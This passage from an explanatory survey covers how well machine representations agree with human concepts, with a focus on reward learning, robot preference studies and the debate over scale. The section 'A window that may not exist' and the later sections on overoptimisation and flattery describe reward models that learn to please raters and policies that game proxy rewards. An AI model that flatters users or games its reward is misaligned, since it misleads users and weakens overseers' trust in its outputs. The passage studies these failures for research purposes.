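*Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) sets out a common framework for cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning, where researchers have faced the same difficulty. It distinguishes three aims: measuring how well two representations agree, bridging them by mapping them into a shared space, and increasing their agreement by changing at least one of them. In these terms, the table F bridges the two representations, and the recovery error measures the disagreement that remains.

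Measures of agreement often compare how two systems respond to the same items. One such measure uses similarity matrices. People rate how similar the items in each pair are, and a program computes the distance between the machine's representations of the same items. The correlation between the two resulting matrices measures agreement. This method doesn't require anyone to name features, and the two representations can have different lengths.

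In the four-state example, suppose the user judges similarity by straight-line distance in d and t. States that differ in one feature are 1 apart, and states that differ in both are about 1.4 apart. The representation (d+t, d−t) stretches all these distances by the same factor, so the correlation is 1. For (d, 1), the correlation is 0.5 because states that differ only in tilt map to the same point.

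Now suppose the robot's list is (d, t, 3·lamp), where lamp is 1 if the desk lamp is on. The lamp happened to be on in two of the four states: when the mug was clear and level, and when it was near and tilted. States that differ in both d and t are still 1.4 apart, but states that differ in only one are now 3.2 apart. This reverses the order of the distances, so the correlation is −1, but the recovery error is 0 because F can give the lamp a weight of zero.

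A similarity matrix compares the whole representation, with every number at its current scale, while recovery error measures how much of the person's representation a weighted sum could extract. This difference matters in practice. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite a study in which most computer vision models initially agreed poorly with people, but a learned linear transformation reduced the gap.

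Another measure uses odd-one-out judgments. People see three items and pick the one that doesn't belong, which implies that the other two are closer to each other than to it. Agreement is the share of these comparisons that match the machine's distances. *Learning Concept Embeddings with Combined Human-Machine Expertise* (2015) cites research in which three-way comparisons varied less than other kinds of similarity judgment but took people the longest. A hundred items form 4,950 pairs but 485,100 questions of the form "is A closer to B than to C?", although many of the answers overlap.

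An odd-one-out answer does not show how much more similar two items are to each other than to the third. It can also reflect the person's preferences, not just her concepts. Suppose she sees three mugs, one level and away from a laptop, one level and near it, and one tilted and away from it. She will probably pick the near mug if she worries most about the laptop, and the tilted one if she worries most about spills.

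The third measure, a linear probe, tests for one concept at a time and can't find a concept that nobody thought to label. A researcher freezes the representation, labels some states with the concept, and fits a weighted sum of the representation's numbers to predict the labels. Yes-or-no labels such as "tilted" are enough, so the researcher doesn't need precise feature values. The researcher must test the probe on new states, because a weighted sum of 100 numbers can fit almost any labelling of 50 states.

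### What two robot studies measured

Bobu and colleagues attribute their 60 per cent figure for supervised embeddings to Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2022), *Latent Space Alignment Using Adversarially Guided Self-Play*, but that study's experiments do not support it. The experiments compare ways of training a neural network to adopt a partner's representation, and none of them uses raw observations as a baseline.

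Tucker and colleagues split each agent into an encoder and a classifier, which turns the encoder's numbers into an answer. They measured the average squared distance between two agents' encodings of the same input, divided by the average for randomly paired inputs. They also tested how well one agent's classifier worked with the other's encodings. They wrote that the distance measure could not be used with people, whose encodings are not available as numbers.

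The experiments between networks covered four tasks, including recognising a handwritten digit and predicting where a hand is reaching. A new network was given between 4 and 32 examples of its partner's encodings. Adding another network during training to penalise encodings unlike the partner's brought the two networks' encodings closer on both measures. The improvement was smaller in the swap test, which registers a difference only when it changes an answer.

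For the experiments with people, the researchers designed the encodings themselves. One design arranged the digits on a plane like the keys of a telephone keypad. Online participants acted as either encoders or classifiers. Classifiers who saw a position from a network trained on this layout with the new method named the right digit 52 per cent of the time, compared with at most 33 per cent for the other networks. Accuracy also depended on the participant's role. In the reaching task, participants who saw a position on a plane identified the target correctly 53 per cent of the time. When participants instead chose the position from five options, they were right 20 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, though that figure comes from only 40 answers.

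Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, used odd-one-out judgments to train a representation as well as to study one. A person watches three robot paths and picks the two most similar. For two similar paths A and P and an odd one N, the loss is

max(‖φ(A) − φ(P)‖² − ‖φ(A) − φ(N)‖² + α, 0)

plus the same expression with A and P exchanged. The constant α is a safety margin. Suppose φ is a single number, α is 1, and the paths start at A = 0, P = 2 and N = 1. The squared distance between the similar paths is 4, and each is 1 away from the odd one, so each term is 4 − 1 + 1 = 4 and the loss is 8. If training moves P to 0.5 and N to 2, both terms become negative before the maximum is taken and the loss falls to 0.

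The researchers tested SIRL on a small grid world and a simulated arm. The input for each arm path was 2,037 numbers, and the simulated user cared about four features, including the cup's angle and its distance from a laptop. They compared SIRL's embedding with one trained only to compress and rebuild the input, with embeddings trained on one or more users' preferences, and with an untrained network. With 1,000 judgments, a linear probe recovered the four features more accurately from SIRL's embedding than from any of the others. Rewards fitted to SIRL's embedding also predicted new preferences better.

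With only 100 judgments on the arm, rewards built on SIRL's embedding were no better than random. Starting from the unsupervised embedding helped in the grid world but hurt on the arm after 1,000 judgments. Embeddings trained on preferences often did worse than the random network, possibly because they had learned spurious features. The test favoured SIRL because the simulated user judged similarity using the same four features that the probe had to recover.

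Ten people then each answered 100 similarity questions about an arm with two relevant features, height above the table and distance from the laptop. The probe's error was about half that of a random network (p < 0.0001). Rewards learned from each person's preferences were also more accurate (p = 0.025). They remained more accurate when the embedding was trained only on the other nine people's judgments, so a new user might not need to answer any similarity questions.

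The effect was much smaller than in simulation. Some participants judged similarity differently when they changed the viewing angle, and some struggled to weigh the two features against each other. The researchers had also told participants which features mattered. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that this nearly "engineered" the participants' representations, so the study doesn't show whether the method would recover people's own concepts.

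### Whether agreement speeds up learning

Agreement is more useful if it predicts how well a system learns from a few human examples. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, derived a surprising prediction about this. Suppose a teacher describes a new object by answering questions such as "is it closer to B than to C?", and the learner's representation reverses a fraction ε of the answers. Each answer then carries less information, as if it had passed through a noisy telephone line. The learner needs more answers by a factor of

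1 / (1 + ε·log₂ε + (1−ε)·log₂(1−ε))

At ε = 0.1, the learner needs about 1.9 times as many answers as a perfectly matched learner. At 0.4 it needs about 34 times as many, and at 0.5 the answers are useless. The formula is symmetric around 0.5, so the factor at 0.9 is 1.9 again. If the representation is known to reverse nine answers in ten, the learner can flip them all and be right nine times in ten. The lamp example is an extreme case, in which the representation's distances contradict the user's on every comparison that has a clear answer, although the representation contains both her features.

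The theory therefore predicts that learners with medium agreement will do worst. Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested this on 491 computer vision models, using more than 425,000 similarity judgments from about 1,200 people. They froze each model's features, fitted small classifiers to 1 to 80 examples of each new image category, and measured accuracy on the rest. The models with the highest and the lowest agreement learned better than those in the middle, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy on the original training task. Models with high agreement also performed better on unusual images, such as sketches of familiar objects.

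Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that agreement with people is often sufficient for learning from little data, but not necessary. Their study compares existing models, which differ in many ways besides agreement, and adjusts for only one of those differences. It also tests image recognition, where every example has a correct label, whereas reward learning relies on choices that may not reveal the reasons behind them.

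Wynn and Sucholutsky (2023) study a setting closer to reward learning in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. Their learner repeatedly chooses among actions described in text and receives a reward based on people's judgments of the chosen action. It has to learn which actions people approve of while avoiding harmful ones. Wynn and Sucholutsky collected similarity judgments about the descriptions from people and several language models. Agreement between the models' judgments and people's supported safer exploration and better generalisation, first on moral judgments and then on ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness.

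This is plausible because a learner with a suitable sense of similarity can generalise from a single bad outcome. If it represents reading a friend's diary and opening her letters as similar, a low score for one also lowers its estimate of the other. But the setting is simpler than the coffee task, because the learner receives a judgment of each action and doesn't have to work out from a path whether the user cared about the laptop or the curve.

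### Containing a concept and using it

None of these measures shows whether a particular reward uses a concept that its representation contains. Suppose the robot's representation is (d, d+t). Subtracting the first number from the second gives t, so a probe recovers tilt perfectly. The table compares two rewards built on this representation.

| Test | Weights (−2, 0) | Weights (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
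| Can a probe recover tilt? | Yes, exactly | Yes, exactly |
| Change in reward when the cup tilts and stays in place | 0 | −1 |
| Change in reward when a level cup moves near the laptop | −2 | −2 |

The two rewards have the same representation, so every measure of agreement gives them the same result, even though only the second penalises tilt. Finding this difference requires an intervention, which means changing the concept while holding everything else fixed and recording the effect on the reward.

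Tilting the cup while holding its position fixed shows whether tilt affects the reward. Observing the reward alone could mislead. If the cup was tilted in every recorded state near the laptop and level everywhere else, the first reward would have a correlation of −1 with tilt, although tilt has no effect on it.

The example also shows how an intervention can go wrong. Suppose a researcher edits the representation directly instead of tilting a real or simulated cup. The probe for tilt has weights (−1, 1), so she might add (−1, 1) to the representation to increase tilt. This raises t by 2, but it also lowers d by 1. The first reward then rises by 2, and she might conclude that tilt increases this reward. To change tilt alone, she would have to add (0, 1).

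One test situation may not be enough either. For the user who minds a mug over her laptop only when it is full, a correct reward doesn't change when an empty mug moves over the laptop, but it falls by 2.2 points when a full mug does. A researcher who tested only empty mugs would conclude that the reward doesn't depend on the laptop.

The intervention also shows the direction and size of the effect, which the researcher can compare with the user's choices between two paths that differ only in tilt. If the reward rises with tilt but the user prefers the level cup, the robot has the right concept and is using it wrongly. The feeding robot that pushed its spoon past the patient's mouth had a similar fault.

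The equivalent test for a chatbot's reward model is to rewrite a reply so that only one attribute changes, as the RATE method tries to do. Editing the model's hidden state avoids rewriting the text but can alter several concepts at once, as happened when Fein's group removed a direction representing agreement with the user.

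## Whether scale and pretraining remove the mismatch

Bobu and colleagues' argument depends on the claim that nothing makes a robot's representation agree with a person's by default. Critics of this claim expect ordinary progress in machine learning to produce most of that agreement. As networks grow and train on more varied data, they should come to represent the world much as people do, so that a few answers from a user are enough to identify what she wants. No single author defends this whole case, and its parts come mostly from work on other subjects.

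### The case for scale

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that take advantage of computation had been the most effective by a large margin. He attributed this to the falling cost of computation. The amount available barely changes during a typical research project, so the quickest way to improve a system is to build in human knowledge. Over a slightly longer period, far more computation becomes available, and general methods overtake those that rely on human knowledge.

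A hand-written formula for the distance to a laptop is built-in knowledge of this kind. It works today, but a faster computer doesn't improve it, whereas a network trained on video may learn about phones and tablets that no engineer listed. But the lesson applies only partly to rewards. In most of AI, researchers can score a system against a known goal, such as winning a game. A reward learner has to find out what the goal is, and it can't do that with more computation alone.

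Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, explain why scale might produce good features. They propose that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one representation, a statistical model of the world the data come from. They give three reasons. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. A larger network can express more functions, so it is more likely to reach the best representation. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues think this tendency strengthens with size.

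They also derive the claim for an idealised world. A network learns to tell whether two observations, a and b, occurred close together. In the ideal case, the product of its descriptions of a and b equals, up to a constant,

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

which measures how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. As a simplified example, suppose that mugs appear in 10 per cent of scenes, desks in 10 per cent, and both in 4 per cent. They occur together four times as often as chance predicts, and the logarithm of 4 is 1.39. If captions record exactly the same events as photographs, a network trained on captions and a network trained on photographs both arrive at 1.39.

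The derivation requires each kind of data to record every event without loss. Suppose caption writers leave out the desk in half the scenes that also contain a mug. The captions then mention a desk in 8 per cent of scenes and both objects in 2 per cent. The ratio drops to 2.5 and its logarithm to 0.92, so the two networks no longer agree.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks had representations more similar to one another. Language models that predicted text better also matched vision models more closely in which items they represented as similar. The highest score for this match was only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers leave open whether that is a lot or a little. Most of their evidence compares networks with one another, but one example compares them with people. In that earlier research, Abdou and colleagues found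 that distances between colours in language models resemble the distances people perceive, and that the resemblance grows with model size.

John Wentworth's essay *Alignment By Default* (2020) connects good prediction to human concepts. Wentworth calls a concept a natural abstraction if it summarises the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it. "Tree" is one, because it leaves out details such as the exact positions of molecules, which have no predictable effect at a distance. A network with limited capacity can't track every molecule, so such summaries help it predict. Networks trained only to predict do develop simple internal features for trees.

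Wentworth put the chance that such networks end up with a simple representation of human values at about 70 per cent. He later said he was more confident that they would represent the things people care about than the values themselves. This resembles the distinction between the feature map and the readout. Pretraining could supply features for laptops, tilted cups and objects that water ruins, and a few human judgments could then set their weights. If so, nobody would need to write feature lists or demonstrate features one at a time.

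### A window that may not exist

Wentworth estimated only about a 10 per cent chance that the whole path would lead to a well-aligned system. Even if a network contains a simple representation of human values, he put the chance that further training on human data would lead the system to use it at 10 to 20 per cent. The data comes from a process such as raters choosing between replies, and a capable learner can model that process instead of the values.

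Suppose a pretrained network contains two features, "helps the user" and "raters will approve", which favour the same reply in 95 of every 100 comparisons. In the other five, the raters choose a flattering reply that doesn't help. If raters make a mistake one time in ten, each of those five choices is nine times as probable under "raters will approve" as under "helps the user". Suppose the learner starts with odds of 100 to 1 in favour of "helps the user", perhaps because it is the simpler feature. After 20 comparisons with one such choice, the odds still favour that feature by 11 to 1. After 100 comparisons with five such choices, they favour "raters will approve" by 590 to 1.

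The learner therefore needs enough data to find the right feature, but not so much that it finds a wrong feature that fits the data better. Wentworth writes that no such amount of data may exist. If he is right, collecting more human answers of the same kind can make a learned reward worse, even when the network contains every concept the reward needs.

### Agreement with people and model size

If scale brings networks closer to human concepts, larger networks should agree better with people's judgments of similarity. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, using people's choices of the odd one out among three photographs. The photographs covered 1,854 kinds of object. An earlier project had collected 1.46 million of these choices from 5,301 online workers. It had also gathered 25 answers to each of 1,000 questions, which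 showed that people disagree often enough that no model could match more than about 67 per cent of the answers. Guessing would match 33 per cent.

A network's agreement with people was almost unrelated to its accuracy at classifying photographs (r = 0.099) or its number of parameters. Agreement depended much more on the training objective than on the architecture. Networks trained on captioned images or on larger and more varied collections agreed better with people.

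The researchers then fitted a linear transformation to some of the human answers and tested it on new images. The networks with the largest training sets reached 60 to 61.5 per cent, about four-fifths of the way from guessing to the ceiling. Among them, those trained on captioned images performed similarly even though their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so the researchers doubted that more images would close the gap. The results support only part of the case for scale, because larger networks were no better, but more varied data, which Huh and colleagues also count as scale, helped up to a point.

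Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on 77 language models with 100 million to 42 billion parameters. They asked each model 35,000 questions about 128 objects, each asking which of two objects was more like a third. They used each model's answers to build a map that placed similar objects close together, then measured how much of a map built from 4.7 million human judgments the model's map could explain.

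The number of parameters had limited influence on how well models agreed with people, though some measures of network width did predict agreement. Models trained to follow instructions agreed with people significantly better than models without this training (t = 5.11, p < 0.001). The gain might come from the general human supervision that instruction training adds, but the trained models may also just be better at answering questions in the format the researchers used.

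In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) studied where networks and people still disagree. They collected new odd-one-out judgments on images from different broad categories, images from a single category, and sets with two images from one category and one from another. The table shows how often networks matched the majority's answer before and after the researchers retrained them on human-like judgments.

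| Kind of question | Pretrained networks | After retraining | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Within one category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Across a category boundary | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The retrained networks could beat the last column because they were matching the majority, while individual people often depart from it. Before retraining, the weakest network did barely better than guessing on broad categories. One network placed lizards close to plants and fruit with similar textures or colours. The researchers also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google models that handle both text and images. These matched or slightly beat the better pretrained vision networks but did much worse than the retrained ones. Google has since released stronger models, so the result may not hold for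 them.

The researchers fitted a transformation of one network to existing human judgments, used that network to answer 10 million new questions, and trained the other networks on its answers. On broad categories, the relative gain in agreement was 19 per cent for the network that had started with the highest agreement and 94 per cent for the one that gained most. The retrained networks also did better on 32 of 40 tests of recognising a category from a single example.

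This result gives both sides some support. Pretraining on very large datasets left a clear mismatch, as Bobu and colleagues would expect. But one general collection of human judgments corrected much of it for every network, without any effort from the networks' eventual users.

Networks also seem to base similarity on different properties than people do. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) compares a set of about 70 dimensions fitted to people's odd-one-out answers with another set fitted to the answers of VGG-16, an older image network. Two raters labelled each dimension. People's dimensions mostly concerned meaning, such as whether an object is food, while the network's more often concerned appearance, such as whether it is round or green. Four other networks showed the same tendency. For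 a coffee robot, this would mean that a lesson about a laptop carries over to a flat black tray more readily than to a phone.

A mismatch of this kind may also make features harder to interpret. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) reports that across six vision models, how well people could interpret a model's features did not correlate with the model's performance, but correlated strongly with how closely the model agreed with people on broad similarity judgments. With only six models, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation between performance and interpretability.

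### Convergence between networks

Networks could also converge on something people don't share, and their convergence is weaker than it first appeared. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that common similarity scores rise with network size even when the representations being compared are unrelated.

Suppose two networks describe the same 1,000 images, and someone shuffles one set of descriptions so that they no longer match the images. A fair similarity score would then be close to zero, but many scores that compare whole representations stay well above it, and the excess grows with the number of values in each description. Deeper networks also have more chances to match by luck, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of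 layers, while two 24-layer networks have 576.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the data many times and counting only the part of a score that exceeds what shuffling usually produces. The apparent convergence in whole-representation scores then largely disappeared. Networks still overlapped significantly in which items were close neighbours, but they no longer showed convergence in how far apart those neighbours were. Two networks may therefore both place phones near laptops but differ in how close together they place them.

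These findings fit the human comparisons fairly well. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues also conclude that networks capture similarity among closely related things better than relations between broad categories, although the networks' scores within categories were low too. An earlier correction method by Muttenthaler's group, which the survey *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* describes, relied on this difference. It transformed a network's features to match human judgments while preserving the network's original local neighbourhoods, and improved both agreement with people and performance on other tasks.

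Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean*, measured neighbour agreement between vision and language models on sets of 1,024 captioned images. For each item, they found the ten nearest images according to the vision model and the ten nearest captions according to the language model. The score is the average fraction of neighbours that the two lists share, which would be about 0.01 by chance.

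Herbst and colleagues tested whether language models that score higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, agree more with a vision model. Across 21 language models, the correlation was 0.66 with detailed captions written by people, 0.46 with noisy Wikipedia captions, and a non-significant 0.26 with short machine-written captions. It was still 0.59 after the researchers shortened the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. They cite a 2026 study by Koepke and colleagues in which the trend on Wikipedia captions did not extend to newer models. The trend reappeared with better captions, but scores on a set of mathematics problems showed no significant correlation with agreement.

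With good captions, separately trained vision and language models reached agreement scores above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. The best agreement was never in the final layer, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that a reward can do better when it uses an intermediate layer. About 100 of the thousands of dimensions in the language models' representations contained most of the agreement.

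A network's representation also changes with its instructions. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) reports that larger language models agreed more with vision and audio networks when their prompts included a suitable cue to see or hear. The internal states under the two cues were also easier to tell apart in larger models. This resembles how people simplify a scene differently for each task, and a developer might use it by telling the model what the user cares about.

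*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) comes closer to human preferences by comparing pairs of pictures that illustrated the same text, one of which people had preferred. It tested how well a linear map could predict a vision model's representation of each picture from a language model's representation of the text, and the reverse. The prediction was significantly better for the preferred pictures in both directions (p < 0.001). The two models were trained separately, so this is good evidence that pretraining captures something about what people like. But raters probably preferred many of these pictures because they fitted the text better, which any good model of text and images could detect. The test doesn't show whether the models also capture differences in taste.

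### Larger reward models under optimisation

A reward model can have excellent features and still fail once a policy optimises against it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao and colleagues, like Aouad and colleagues' later study, used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The researchers trained proxy reward models on its labels, then optimised replies against a proxy and tracked the gold model's scores.

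With reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

where d measures how far training has moved the chatbot from its starting point (the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence), and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy's size and training data. The curve rises at first and then falls. Setting its slope to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold score is β times d.

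Suppose α is 1. With β at 0.5, the score peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7 and returns to zero when d reaches 7.4. With β at 0.4, it peaks at 1.79 when d is 4.5 and returns to zero when d reaches 12.2. A proxy with a smaller β therefore allows more optimisation and a larger gain before the score falls. Under this formula, a larger reward model can postpone overoptimisation, but only a β of zero would remove it.

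Gao and colleagues found that α and β changed smoothly with the size of the reward model but less regularly with the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues point out that the earlier work gave no explicit law for the effect of data, and they tried to supply one with their √log M curve.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments in place of the true reward and found the same rise and fall in methods that train a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. Smaller models relied more on simple cues such as length, which supports the case for scale. But correcting for length did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

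Fein and colleagues found similarly mixed results when they tested reward models for flattery. The larger of the two Skywork-Qwen models sided with a user's wrong suggestion much less often than the smaller one, but the AllenAI model, which is as large as the larger Skywork-Qwen model, did so more often than either. How developers trained each model seems to have mattered at least as much as its size.

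The experiments with a gold model provide little evidence about mismatch between people and machines, because no people take part. The gold model is a neural network of the same general kind as the proxies, so it probably scores replies using features that the proxies can learn. The decline in its score comes from limited data, limited capacity and heavy optimisation. If people judge replies by concepts that the networks lack, the decline could begin earlier with human raters than these curves predict.

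### What pretraining cannot supply

Even if the critics are right that a pretrained network represents everything any user cares about, the learner still has to find out which of those things matter to a particular user, and how much. Developers can keep adding pretraining data, but that doesn't make users willing to answer more questions.

A robot could avoid asking her anything by using a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, as its reward function. The model would score each camera image for how well the robot is carrying the coffee. Its scores would reflect preferences common in its training data, such as keeping cups upright and liquids away from electronics. This would probably be a better start than an engineer's list of features for most users, but it would be wrong for someone who uses a broken laptop as a tray.

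Knowledge of what is typical can slow learning about someone unusual. Suppose nine users in ten want the coffee kept away from laptops and choose the detour 90 per cent of the time. The tenth doesn't care and chooses it half the time. A learner that initially treats the two types as equally likely needs four or five of her choices, on average, to become 90 per cent sure that she doesn't care. A learner that starts with the correct proportions needs about nine, because it initially gives a 90 per cent probability to her being like the others. It will still be right more often across all users, because most of them are of the first type.

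In the odd-one-out studies, even a perfect model of the average person would match only about two-thirds of individual answers. The remaining third is partly due to carelessness and presumably partly due to real differences between people. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues acknowledge that human representations may vary between individuals and cultures, and that the models they used don't account for context.

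A network can also hold a concept that its reward ignores, like the robot whose representation contained tilt but whose weights gave it no effect. Wentworth makes a related point by imagining a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. It would contain all there is to know about their values, yet nobody could use it as a reward without working out which pattern of molecules to look at. He thinks learning the concept is easier than pointing the system at it.

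As a network's model of the world improves, it may also become less like the models of the people the network is learning from. Alice went to the restaurant because she didn't know that the building in front of the bakery was unlocked. If Huh and colleagues are right, larger networks will converge on a map that shows the building as unlocked. Their maps will be more accurate, but no closer to Alice's. But a network that has read a great deal of human writing may also predict people's mistaken beliefs, and so represent both the accurate map and Alice's, which the learner needs.

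Huh and colleagues list further limits on convergence. Networks with access to different information cannot converge completely; for example, no caption conveys everything about watching a solar eclipse. They see less convergence in robotics, where expensive and slow hardware limits the amount and variety of data. Systems built for a single purpose may find shortcuts that bear little relation to reality. They also suggest that some of the convergence may arise because researchers prefer systems that behave like people, in which case other designs might not converge on human-like concepts.

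A capable network might rely on concepts that people don't have. The coffee robot, for example, might learn to predict spills from a faint pattern of ripples that no person notices. A reward based on the ripples could protect the laptop better than a rule about tilt. But the user couldn't check whether the robot was interpreting them correctly, and she could correct a mistake only after coffee had reached the desk. Limiting the robot to her concepts would avoid this problem but lose the benefit. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues accept a version of this trade-off when they write that perfect agreement with people may not always be desirable, because human judgment has its own flaws and contradictions.

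### Predictions that separate the two sides

Both sides can accept that pretrained features beat untrained ones and that a robot needs some information from its user. They disagree about how the amount of human data needed changes as networks grow, and researchers can test this.

| Test | If the mismatch persists | If scale removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a readout to the same 50 answers from one user, on networks of increasing size | Accuracy levels off well below the user's own consistency | Accuracy approaches her own consistency |
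| Add human similarity judgments or feature labels at each size | The gain stays about the same | The gain shrinks towards zero |
| Optimise hard against each reward and have people judge the results | Larger networks keep failing where people use concepts the networks lack | Such failures become rare |

The existing evidence comes closest to the test in the middle row. Retraining on human-like judgments improved every network on broad categories, but it helped least where agreement was already highest. The gain seems to shrink as agreement rises, but those networks differed in training objectives and data as well as size, and they recognised objects in photographs rather than learning rewards.

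RAPL's test on a simulated robot arm is closer to reward learning. Adjusting the features to the user's rankings greatly raised the success rate. But RAPL didn't repeat the test with encoders of different sizes, so the result doesn't show whether a larger encoder would have needed the adjustment.

A cleaner experiment would use one family of networks in several sizes, all trained on the same data, and give each the same answers from the same users. It would include some users with unusual preferences, since a network that has learned only what is typical would do well on everyone else. It would also ask each user some questions twice. Otherwise, if a reward predicts 80 per cent of a user's answers, researchers cannot tell whether the network lacks one of her concepts or whether she would repeat only 80 per cent of her answers.
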